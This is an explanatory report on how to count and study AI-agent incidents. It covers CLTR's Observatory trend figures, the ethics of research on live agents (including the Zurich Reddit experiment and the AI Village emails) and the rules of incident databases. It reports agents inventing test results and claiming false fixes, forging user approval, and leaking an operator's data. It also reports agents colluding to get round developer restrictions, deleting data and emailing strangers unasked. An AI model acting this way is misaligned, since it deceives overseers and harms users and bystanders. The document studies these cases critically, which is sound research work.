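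A constant rate of false alarms would have hidden part of the rise rather than caused it. CLTR counted 65 incidents among 31,159 screened posts in the first month and 319 among 53,449 in the last. Ignoring duplicates, a steady false acceptance rate of 0.15% would account for 47 of the 65 and 80 of the 319. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 18 to 239, or about thirteenfold, compared with about fivefold in the raw counts. False alarms could explain the rise only if their rate grew, which might have happened if, for instance, later posts contained more alarming screenshots with innocent explanations. The 0.3% rate could only be the average of a rate that grew, because just 0.2% of the screened posts scored 5 or more in the first month.

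### Why the count rose

The first and last months in CLTR's comparison each cover 32 days, and the count in the last was 4.9 times the count in the first. Given random variation in counts of this size, the true ratio could be between about 3.8 and 6.4, so chance does not plausibly explain the increase. CLTR's significance tests also show that the number of recorded incidents really rose, but they don't identify the cause.

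The number of recorded incidents is the product of several things:

incidents recorded = agent tasks × share that go wrong × share that users notice and post × share of those posts that CLTR finds and scores 5 or more

If the number of tasks grew by a factor of 2.5 and each of the last two shares grew by a factor of 1.4, the count would grow by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 4.9 with no change in how agents behave.

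People used agents more, as the doubling of Claude Code's user base early in 2026 shows. CLTR also lists nine new models released during the study, along with OpenClaw, a new product whose users often give an agent access to their email and files. The same model does more visible damage when it has access to more data that it can delete. CLTR's scoring model recorded which AI systems each post mentioned, so the researchers could leave OpenClaw out of every month and see how much of the rise remains.

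Reports can increase even when use does not. After a famous case, other users know what to look for and that their posts will find an audience. The matplotlib dispute took place in mid-February, in the final month. One way to test for this effect would be to follow a fixed group of users who were already posting about their agents in October, since newcomers attracted by the publicity would not affect that group's count.

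The evidence in posts may also have improved. A coding agent prints a list of its actions, so a screenshot of its output tends to be more convincing than a screenshot of a chat. Behaviour that scored 4 in October could score 5 in February because the user captured more of it. In that case, 4s should have become rarer relative to 5s, whereas a real increase in misbehaviour should have raised both. CLTR published the breakdown only for scores of 5 and above, so readers can't make this comparison.

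The remaining possibility is that agents became more prone to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as a possible explanation but say their method cannot reliably track it. Doing so would require a controlled test of old and new models.

### What remains after dividing 4.9 by 1.7

CLTR addressed the reporting problem by comparing credible incidents with the volume of discussion. Between the two months, incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, screened posts by 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction by 1.3. Incidents per screened post therefore nearly tripled (4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9). This is good evidence that the rise in incidents was not simply due to people complaining more about AI, since complaints grew much more slowly.

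The 2.9 does not show that agents became more prone to scheme, because the number of screened posts is a poor substitute for the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved. Screened posts include complaints about ordinary chatbots, so their number could grow slowly even if the use of agents grew quickly. If agents performed six times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, incidents per task fell by 18%. If they performed twice as many, incidents per task rose by a factor of about 2.5. Everything CLTR measured is compatible with both cases.

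Outside researchers could get a better denominator by counting all the posts on X that show an agent's transcript, including those in which the user is pleased. Suppose there were 20,000 of these in the first month and 90,000 in the last. Incidents would then make up 0.33% of these posts in the first month and 0.35% in the last, so most of the apparent surge would disappear. If transcript posts had grown less, more of the surge would remain unexplained. This comparison accounts for growth in both use and sharing, but not for a change in users' preference for posting failures over successes.

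### Incidents that nobody found

Shaffer Shane and colleagues rely on users' posts, so they expect their count to favour dramatic cases from people who work in technology and to miss much of what happens inside companies, where staff often cannot publish transcripts. The Observatory's count also leaves out anything agents successfully conceal, so it could fall if agents became better at hiding what they do.

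Ecologists have a method for estimating what they failed to find, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Two searches for incidents can serve as the two catches. Say a search of X finds 60 incidents and a search of Reddit finds 40, with 12 in both. The Reddit search found 12 of the 60 already known from X, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the incidents there were, its 40 imply a total of 200:

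60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the searches found 88 different incidents, so both missed about 112. The estimated total of 200 is sensitive to the overlap between the searches. It would be 300 if they had 8 incidents in common and 150 if they had 16.

The formula assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Widely shared cases break this assumption because almost any search will find them. If 8 of the 12 incidents found by both searches were widely shared, the searches found 52 and 32 other incidents, with 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 416. Adding the 8 back makes 424, more than double the first estimate of 200. Researchers should therefore estimate widely shared and obscure cases separately.

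Other failures push the estimate up by making the overlap too small. People who post on X may seldom use Reddit, or a researcher may not recognise two descriptions of the same event. The method also cannot account for incidents that nobody posted, because no search of public posts could have found them.

CLTR searched only X, so it had no second sample to compare with its own. It reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, held only "a small fraction" of the incidents CLTR found, but the calculation requires the actual number of incidents that appear in both. The totals can't replace that number, because the two sources cover different things. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries in the database from May to July 2026, but these can concern older events and many kinds of harm that CLTR does not look for.

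Developers know of many more cases than outsiders do. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these come from tests, where no user could have posted about them, so dividing the Observatory's total by this number would not give the share of incidents that become public.

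### Whether July 2026 was a record

CLTR published newer figures on 28 August 2026. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and a total of 1,664 by 9 August. The periods differ in length, so the daily average is the fairest comparison.

| Period | Days | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
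| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's count was nearly double June's, far too large a jump to be chance, but it only returned the series to its level in February and March. The 30 days up to 7 August set the record, beating the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. July did not set a record, but The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) uses "record high" in the headline of an article about July. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), published on 8 September, calls the last two months the highest since monitoring began, which cannot be true of June.

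The new record also exceeds the previous one by only a small margin. If the March peak covered 30 days too, it was about 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new record. Two periods with the same underlying rate would typically differ by about that much (the standard deviation of the difference is √(338 + 315), or about 26). A 30-day period can also end on any day of the month, so there are many more chances for a record than there would be with calendar months.

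It is unclear what period the total covers. The News International and the headline of the Sina article both place "more than 1,600" incidents in 2026, but the Sina article's text gives 1,664 as the number identified up to 9 August. If that is a running total, it presumably includes incidents from the last months of 2025.

The later figures make the fivefold rise look less like a steady trend. Over the five months of the original study, CLTR's statistical model estimated growth of about 47% a month. At that pace, the Observatory would have recorded more than 1,900 incidents in July. Instead, the daily rate halved between March and June, with no sign that use of agents had halved too. Excitement around OpenClaw may explain part of the early peak, since new users who posted about everything their agents did would have raised the count until they lost interest. Activity on Moltbook, whose agents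 run on OpenClaw, also fell steeply after the first weeks. Developers may also have fixed some of the faults.

Publicity is a plausible cause of the rise in July. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, and *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Users who read such news might watch their agents more closely and be more willing to post. CLTR could test this with its daily counts, because a rise caused by publicity should begin after the news broke.

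A news story about one count of incidents can be counted as an incident in another. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that logs AI incidents from press reports, and it records the story about July's figures as an incident.

### Changes that nobody announced

A series of measurements that runs for months also compares different software under the same name, because developers make unannounced changes. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) measured how much such changes can matter by showing agents forum posts that another user had challenged and recording how often the agents declined to respond.

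In Claude Code, the default name "opus" points to whichever version Anthropic currently serves. On a Reddit forum about building computers, an agent running under this name declined 32% of the challenges, give or take 15 percentage points. When the researchers specified a particular version, the agent declined 7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scaffold and the standing instructions rather than to the model, but their estimates of the separate contributions are too imprecise to rank with confidence.

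The effect also depended on the setting. The same comparison showed almost no difference on Moltbook. The share of declined challenges differed between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, by 3.3 percentage points on the computer forum and by 50.3 on another Reddit forum. A researcher therefore cannot measure the effect of an update once and subtract it from every series.

Declining to answer a forum post is a long way from deleting a database, but the lesson for record-keeping carries over. An incident record should include the following:

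- the exact model version, and whether the user chose it or accepted a default
- the scaffold and its version
- the standing instructions
- the tools and permissions
- the user's request, and the date of the event as well as of the post

A screenshot on X usually shows the product's name and part of the exchange. CLTR could ask users for the missing details, at least for the most serious cases. Without them, CLTR can't tell whether a rise in incidents labelled "Claude" comes from a new model, a new default permission or a change in what users ask for.

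If CLTR replaces Claude Opus 4.6 or edits its instructions, some of the difference between two months will also come from the change in scoring. Rescoring a fixed set of old posts after each change would reveal this. Another possible source of error is that a Claude model scores posts about Claude and may be more lenient towards them. Comparing its scores with people's scores, separately for each developer, would test this, but 52 posts are too few.

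### Errors mistaken for intent

Scheming requires both misalignment and covertness, but CLTR's count includes posts that show only one of them, such as a post about an agent openly ignoring an instruction. The scoring model rated the two properties separately for every post, so CLTR could publish how many of the 698 incidents showed both, which would be a much better measure of scheming.

Many of the cases could also be plain mistakes. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. An agent that misunderstood which folder the user meant would have done the same. Amazon's agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud service when it decided to delete and rebuild an environment, but that decision could have been poor judgement without any hidden aim. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the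 more serious harms in their data are hard to attribute to scheming. They told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but a screenshot often contains too little information to distinguish an error from scheming.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of intent. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, invented results to support the claim, and then wrote that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". A language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one, whether or not it is the real cause. The invented results are better evidence than the confession, because they would be misleading whatever the motive.

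CLTR found several cases in which an agent forged its user's approval. These look more deliberate, but they could still be mistakes. Language models work by continuing text, so a model can write the user's next message by accident and then treat it as real. A model that does this should invent all sorts of user messages, most of them useless to it, while a deceptive model should invent them mainly when it needs permission. A researcher with full session logs could check which pattern holds, but someone who collects only posts from alarmed users will see the forged approvals and miss the harmless inventions.

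Mistakes and deception also need different remedies. A confirmation prompt before large deletions would prevent many mistakes, but an agent that forges approvals could bypass it.

### A checklist for claimed trends

- Find out what the number counts: posts, incidents, or incidents per task. Check how the researchers removed duplicates, and whether the dates refer to events or to posts about them.
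- Look for a denominator. If there is none, ask how fast the use of agents grew over the same period.
- Convert the figures to daily averages and look at the whole series, including any months between the ones in the headline.
- For a "record", find the previous peak, the length of the period and the margin.
- Check that the search terms, the scoring model and the threshold stayed the same.
- Look for a random sample of accepted and rejected cases that people checked by hand.
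- Take out the most common product and see whether the trend survives.
- Compare the start of the rise with the dates of product launches and major news stories.
- Ask whether the records identify the model version, scaffold, instructions and permissions.
- Compare the word in the headline, such as "scheming", with what the researchers actually scored.

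## Ethics of studying live agents

The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts from people who did not sign up for a study. Most research on live agents also affects people who did not sign up, such as the operator who gave an agent its instructions, the moderator who cleans up after it or the stranger who receives its email. Before they start, researchers have to decide what they owe these people, and most of the rules they can turn to predate AI agents.

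### Are people being studied?

Chen and colleagues spent a month reading posts on Moltbook and similar sites, and wrote that their study used public data and "does not involve human subjects". This claim matters because ethics boards review research on human subjects, so if a study has none, nobody outside the team has to check the plan.

US federal rules count a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses identifiable private information about them (Department of Health and Human Services, *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, 2020). Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for the research. Private information includes anything a person provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, such as a medical record.

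Someone who only reads Moltbook doesn't interact with anybody, and a public post is not usually private information, so the statement is defensible for most of what Chen and colleagues did. But the fact that a post is public doesn't settle whether the information in it is private. Suppose a man tells his agent about a diagnosis so that it can book appointments, and the agent mentions the diagnosis on Moltbook, where its profile links to his X account. A researcher who saves the post now holds identifiable information that the man never chose to publish and expected to stay private. A board could decide either way, since the definition does not address agents that publish their users' private information. Luo and colleagues found that about a third of the Moltbook agents they studied had revealed sensitive details about their owners, and Chen and colleagues describe an agent that leaked its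 operator's private information in retaliation.

Chen and colleagues also drew conclusions about people. One of their four main observations is that operators learn about their own habits by configuring their agents. Their evidence was their own experience as operators and posts by three X users, whom they identified by account name. The federal rules would probably still not apply, because the posts were public.

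Other Moltbook researchers have made similar statements for different reasons. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes a public dataset of the site's posts, bases its exemption on the claim that autonomous agents generated all the content. Li's study of posting times gives good reason to doubt this claim. The archive's ethics statement also concedes that operators may not have expected or agreed to the archiving. *MoltNet* (2026) describes its data as free of personally identifiable information, but notes that many agents are linked to their owners' X accounts. The researchers left those links out of their analysis, which protects owners more than describing the data as free of such information does.

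*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) sets out ethical guidelines for computer security research. It focuses on whether the research could harm people, including those it does not study, which avoids the argument over who counts as a subject. Under these guidelines, researchers should first list everyone with a stake in the work, such as users, site owners and victims of crime, and then weigh the benefits and harms for each group. In the example above, a researcher who never contacts the man could still hurt him by quoting the post in a paper.

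*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Association of Internet Researchers' guidelines as covering platform consent, privacy expectations and "contextual integrity", the principle that information should travel only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. The agent broke this principle when it posted the diagnosis, and a researcher who repeats the post would break it again.

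| Guidance | Main question | Likely answer for a study that only reads Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Does the researcher interact with people or obtain identifiable private information about them? | Usually no, but unclear where an agent has revealed its owner's secrets |
| *The Menlo Report* | Could the research harm anyone? | Yes, mainly by exposing owners |
| Association of Internet Researchers | Does the use fit the setting in which people shared the information? | It depends on the post |

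The US rules apply only to research that a federal department conducts or supports, and they exclude journalism about specific individuals, so they mostly don't cover volunteers like the Swarmchasers. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of academic studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Approval doesn't guarantee that a community will accept the work. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her co-authors had ethical approval for a paper, but retracted it after complaints that it had distressed the people it described.

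Researchers studying Moltbook could state that they did not contact operators but that the data may contain information about them, rather than declaring that there are no human subjects. They could also describe how they protected that information, so that readers can judge the precautions.

### Watching, provoking and running agents

Researchers who only observe agents are the least likely to do harm. The Moltbook Observatory, which collects the archive's data, records the site without posting or interacting with agents, according to *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026). But researchers who only observe have to wait for the behaviour they want to study, and can seldom establish what caused it.

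Some researchers therefore provoke a response. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), one author applied for a job on a marketplace where agents pay people to do small tasks. The author followed a public Instagram page, as the task required, and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The researchers had no institution and so no ethics board, and they limited themselves to this one test, which could hardly have hurt anyone.

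A slightly different test could do much more harm. Suppose a researcher asks a stranger's agent for its owner's calendar, and the agent sends it. The researcher has obtained private information about a person by manipulating that person's software. *The Menlo Report* points out that the federal definition of intervention could include manipulating someone's computing devices. The owner would very probably be a human subject, even though the researcher had communicated only with a machine.

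Sen and colleagues compare this kind of research to medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The doctors must show that no other method would answer the question, keep the dose as low as possible and protect third parties from infection. Computer scientists have not always met comparable standards. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the Linux kernel project to see whether its reviewers would notice, without telling the maintainers or first getting proper approval. A researcher who had an agent submit flawed code to test how projects handle AI contributions would be repeating that experiment. It would be better to ask a project's lead maintainer for permission and agree on how to withdraw the code before it reaches users.

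Researchers who run their own agents can stop them at any time, so they bear more responsibility for what the agents do than an observer would. In a closed laboratory, only people who agreed to take part are exposed to the risk, but agents that can post online or send email can also reach people who never agreed.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used Reddit's r/changemyview forum to measure how persuasive language models are, without telling anyone on the forum. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 AI-written comments from 33 accounts in the archive that moderators later released.

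For each post, the researchers' software generated sixteen replies, had a language model pick the best and posted it after a random delay. The bots had much less freedom than an agent like Copilot, and the researchers said they had checked every comment for harm. Some replies used only the content of the post, and others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A third group was tailored to the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model inferred from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions to that model falsely said the users had given informed consent. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

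A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed plans for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, one of which used chatbots in online forums. According to 404 Media, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. According to the moderators' announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the researchers also switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

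The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and informed the forum's users on 26 April.

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people targeted by a real influence campaign would not know about it either. They added that the forum's users ask to hear opposing arguments, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking a rule. The university initially told the moderators that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

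Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the Reddit forum itself, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). People debate there because they believe they are talking to other people, and the experiment gave them reason to doubt it. Such experiments could also harm other researchers, since companies have cited earlier scandals when restricting access to data, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025).

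Much of the dispute is about whether the deception was necessary. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI more persuasive than most people (*"The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen"*, 2025). But volunteers in a laboratory know they are in a study, and researchers cannot tell from a downloaded thread whether a live user would have changed their mind. The Zurich researchers were right that their design could provide evidence that these methods could not.

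That still doesn't justify the experiment. The US rules did not bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful test because they allow research without consent under four conditions, which Sen and colleagues list:

1. The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life.
2. The lack of consent does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
3. The research would be impracticable otherwise.
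4. Participants receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The researchers' strongest argument concerns the third condition, and they made some attempt to meet the fourth by asking the moderators to let them inform users. They could argue that they met the first because people on Reddit encounter liars every day. However, few of those liars profile a person's ethnicity and politics before replying, and a survivor of abuse may confide in an invented survivor as they never would in an ordinary opponent. The profiling also makes the second condition very hard to meet.

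The researchers could have used a less deceptive design by asking a forum's moderators to recruit users who accepted that some replies over the next three months might come from AI, without being told which. These users would have been a little more suspicious than usual, so the result would have been less realistic, but they would have chosen to take part. If every forum refused, the researchers would have had to give up the experiment.

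The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so nobody can properly check their preliminary finding that personalised AI replies beat nearly all human commenters. One researcher reported receiving dozens of death threats, which is a reason to protect researchers' identities even when their conduct was wrong.

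### The AI Village emails

The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, where the public can watch AI agents at work. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, and sent him a long thank-you note. Pike responded with a furious public post. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* and found that the agent had also written to two other well-known programmers that morning.

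Sage had seen a warning sign more than a month earlier. In a blog post on 21 November, it reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, though the agents had invented most of the addresses. Willison objected that Sage was concentrating on the mistakes, when the real problem was letting agents email strangers without human review. Even a flawless email would have taken up the time of somebody outside the experiment. He also criticised Sage for sending the emails under the model's name, which led some people to blame Anthropic.

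Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the agents needed email accounts so that researchers could observe them doing real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Sage had now told them not to send unsolicited emails, and he conceded it should probably have done so when they began writing to charities. He expected the wasted time to be minimal. AI Village's summary, which It's FOSS quotes in *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, mentions hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers and complaints from two of them. The agents then started building a prototype that would contact only people who opted in.

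Binksmith has a point about real tasks, because an agent that may contact nobody can't organise an event. But Sage could have let the agents contact people and had a person approve each first message to a stranger. At two minutes a message, checking 300 emails would have taken ten hours over two weeks. An instruction is a weaker safeguard because an agent may ignore it. Disabling the email accounts would not have been enough either because, as Willison noted, agents with free use of a computer could sign up for another account.

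The emails also included a notice that Sage publishes conversations with its agents online by default. A recipient who wrote back to complain could have had their reply published as part of an experiment they never agreed to join. Under the US definition, that exchange would look much like an interaction with a human subject.

Telling recipients that they are dealing with an AI does not solve the problem of unsolicited contact. In 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from a self-described Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's account of its rules, which included never claiming to be human. By that account, its operator had thought about deception, but the agent still sent Schneier an unsolicited email.

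### When an observer should step in

The moderator of DseWiki dealt with OpenAI's agents for weeks without knowing whose they were. For a time he deleted about 100 pages a day, which would take about 50 minutes even at 30 seconds a page. He finally closed the wiki to open editing, so passing visitors could no longer correct or add to it.

The researchers did not have to decide whether to intervene to prevent this harm, because they found the posts almost two months after the agents had stopped editing. If they had found the wiki on 10 June, the moderator would still have been at work, and the agents would not have begun to message each other directly for another six days. A warning that day might have prevented the collusion, in which case most of the evidence would not exist.

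The researchers would have some reasons to wait before warning anyone. They would not have caused the harm, and a warning would change the behaviour they hoped to record. They might also be wrong about who was responsible. A fuller record could help other site owners, and evidence of open collusion between agents could persuade a developer to act where a few odd posts would not.

The case for an early warning is stronger. While the researchers waited, the moderator would be harmed for the sake of their data without having been asked. *The Menlo Report* tells researchers to minimise probable harm, and in this case an email could have done so. Researchers can preserve the existing evidence by copying the public pages before they send the warning. They would lose only data on later behaviour, and they have no right to let that behaviour continue when it harms someone else.

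Whom to warn depends on who can stop the harm.

| Who receives the warning | What they can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Block the agents and save server logs | They may delete evidence, or not reply |
| Operator | Stop the agent and explain its instructions | They may be unknown, or may hide what they did |
| Developer | Check its logs and stop its own agents on every site | It may be the wrong company, or act without telling the site |

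Researchers who see an agent causing harm should usually tell the site owner first and ask them to keep the logs. If the operator can be identified, researchers should tell them at the same time, unless the operator seems to have ordered the harm. Telling the developer becomes more urgent if the agents are active on many sites. Researchers should decide separately which company to tell before publication and how much notice to give it.

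Researchers can reasonably delay acting on some of what they observe. If an agent posts dull comments on a forum that few people read, a researcher can watch for a week without hurting anyone. The researcher should set the time limit beforehand, because it is tempting to extend a study just as the behaviour becomes interesting. A researcher who finds exposed passwords, leaked medical details or an attack on someone's computer should stop waiting and act at once.

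People who caused the behaviour have a stronger duty than people who found it. Sage and OpenAI could each stop their own agents. Whatever OpenAI did about its agents in June, it could also have told the wiki's host that the agents were its own and offered to help clean up.

### What researchers may publish

The wiki researchers and CLTR, the think tank behind the Observatory, both worked with public text but faced different risks, because agents wrote the wiki posts, whereas CLTR's transcripts came from people who chose to share them on X.

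| | Wiki researchers | CLTR |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Agents' posts, some from deleted pages | Users' posts on X, with images or links |
| Grounds for using it | Almost all of it was public | Users had shared it to raise concern |
| Protection of personal data | Redacted it and left out ordinary human activity | Removed usernames, display names and user IDs |
| Other precautions | Hosted a copy, because visits to the wiki are publicly logged | Used only models that do not keep inputs for training |

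The wiki researchers' hosted copy protects readers as well as the wiki's users. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* warns that anyone who visits the original site leaves an IP address in its public logs. The researchers wrote that they had "attempted" to redact all personal information, an appropriately cautious claim for about 18,000 posts. A site that publishes this much data should give people an easy way to report anything the researchers missed.

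CLTR's argument from consent is reasonable for some posts and weaker for others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the posts as reports that users shared for review by their peers. This description fits a programmer who posts a transcript to warn others, but someone who shares an embarrassing exchange as a joke may not expect a government-funded project to score it. A screenshot may also include a colleague's name or a client's file without that person's consent. Removing usernames gives limited protection once a researcher quotes a post, since anyone can search for the exact words.

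Paraphrasing a post makes its source harder to find by searching. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* paraphrases the titles of job offers in the main text and keeps exact quotations for an appendix. The researchers also removed passwords, contact details and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. But sometimes the exact wording is needed as evidence. Volunteers found more sites that OpenAI's agents had used by searching for unusual strings from the wiki posts, and a paraphrase would have left those strings out. Researchers can usually quote agents word for word and paraphrase people, as long as they first check the agents' text for details about the agents' owners.

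Donated session logs need more care than public posts, because a donor cannot consent for the other people whose messages and files appear in them. Researchers could remove that material, or publish only totals and short, checked extracts.

The hardest question about the wiki data is whether to publish the agents' discussions of how to get round OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers made the posts available for anyone to download. The originals were already public, and publishing the data meant that other people could check the findings and site owners could learn what to look for. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* defends its own collection of manipulation techniques on similar grounds. But a searchable collection is much easier to use than thousands of posts on an obscure wiki, and Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues warn that detailed research on vulnerabilities can become a blueprint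 for attackers. Future models may also learn from the published posts, because developers train them on text from the web.

A better compromise would have been to publish the dates, names and most of the text, replace any working instructions with a short description, and give the full version to security researchers and affected site owners. Outsiders could still have verified that agents were cooperating, though they would have had to trust the researchers about the omitted parts until the affected companies had fixed the weaknesses.

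Whether to publish data from an unethical study is a further problem. The moderators of the community in the Zurich study argued that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without permission. The university thought the insights too valuable to suppress. Jaidka and Ahmed have since analysed the bots' comments without the original researchers' results, and found that the bots claimed an identity or referred to someone else's in 67.2% of the comments. Their work helps people recognise covert persuasion and gives the Zurich researchers no publication, so it avoids much of the moderators' objection.

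Jaidka and Ahmed considered their work exempt from ethics review because the posts were "non-human" and contained no personally identifiable information. But the bots were answering real people. By their own count, 46.1% of the comments referred to the identity of the other person or of a group, and some replies were tailored to traits inferred about a real user. Anyone who finds the original thread can see which user it was. An ethics board could well have approved the study, but the fact that software wrote the comments was not a good reason to skip the review.

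### Questions for an ethics board

Independent researchers without a board can put the same questions to someone outside the project.

- Apart from the agents, whom could the study affect? Consider operators, people whose details appear in logs, moderators, and strangers the agents might contact.
- Which of these people will know about the study? If the researchers don't plan to ask permission, is that because asking is impossible or because they expect a refusal?
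- Will the researchers cause any of the behaviour they study? Could existing records, a closed test or informed volunteers answer the question?
- If the researchers run agents, can those agents contact outsiders? Who approves the first message, and how quickly can someone stop them?
- How much work will the study create for the people who maintain the sites, and have they agreed to it?
- If the researchers find harm in progress, whom will they warn, and within how many hours?
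- What personal data will they collect, which companies' models will process it, and when will they delete it?
- Could a reader identify someone by searching for a quotation?
- Who outside the team will check the data for working attack methods before publication?
- Which changes to the design require a new review, and who can stop the study if the researchers ignore the board's advice?

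## Recording agent incidents in databases

Researchers who document an agent's misbehaviour need to record it where others can find it and compare it with similar cases. For example, one deleted database may look like bad luck until it is compared with fifty well-described deletions in which the agents had the same unnecessary permission. Several organisations keep collections of AI incidents, but their rules differ so much that one event can appear once, three times or not at all.

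### Four collections

The AI Incident Database grew out of a spreadsheet that Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started in 2018. It opened to the public in November 2020 and covers "harms or near harms" from AI of every kind. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors decide whether to accept it, and they group reports of the same event into one numbered incident. The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). It has far fewer incidents. The numbers assigned to them had reached at least 1783 by late 2026, according to the database's *Large language model developers* page.

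The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses language models to pick out relevant events from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

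The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each one by severity, cause and type of risk, based on the database's reports. Of the four collections, only METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is devoted to agents. METR includes cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, even if no one was harmed, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

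| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | Harm or near harm that an editor accepts | Harm or plausible future harm in the news | Same as the AI Incident Database | Agent clearly acted against its user's intention |
| Size in 2026 | 6,173 reports in May; incident numbers up to at least 1783 | About 19,500 entries on 1 December | Same incidents | 44 cases |
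| Speed | Weeks to years | Days after the news | Later than the AI Incident Database | Updated as METR finds cases |
| Main bias | News coverage and what editors choose to research | Heavily covered events, and forecasts | As the AI Incident Database, plus the model's errors | Developers that disclose the most |

If an agent deleted a failing test from a calendar library after its user had told it not to, the incident would meet METR's rule. No newspaper would cover it, so the two news-based collections would almost certainly miss it. A scam that uses a cloned voice belongs in both news-based collections but not in METR's list. Adding the four totals, or checking one against another, would therefore make little sense.

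### What the totals reflect

The editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton, one of the editors, placed only 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

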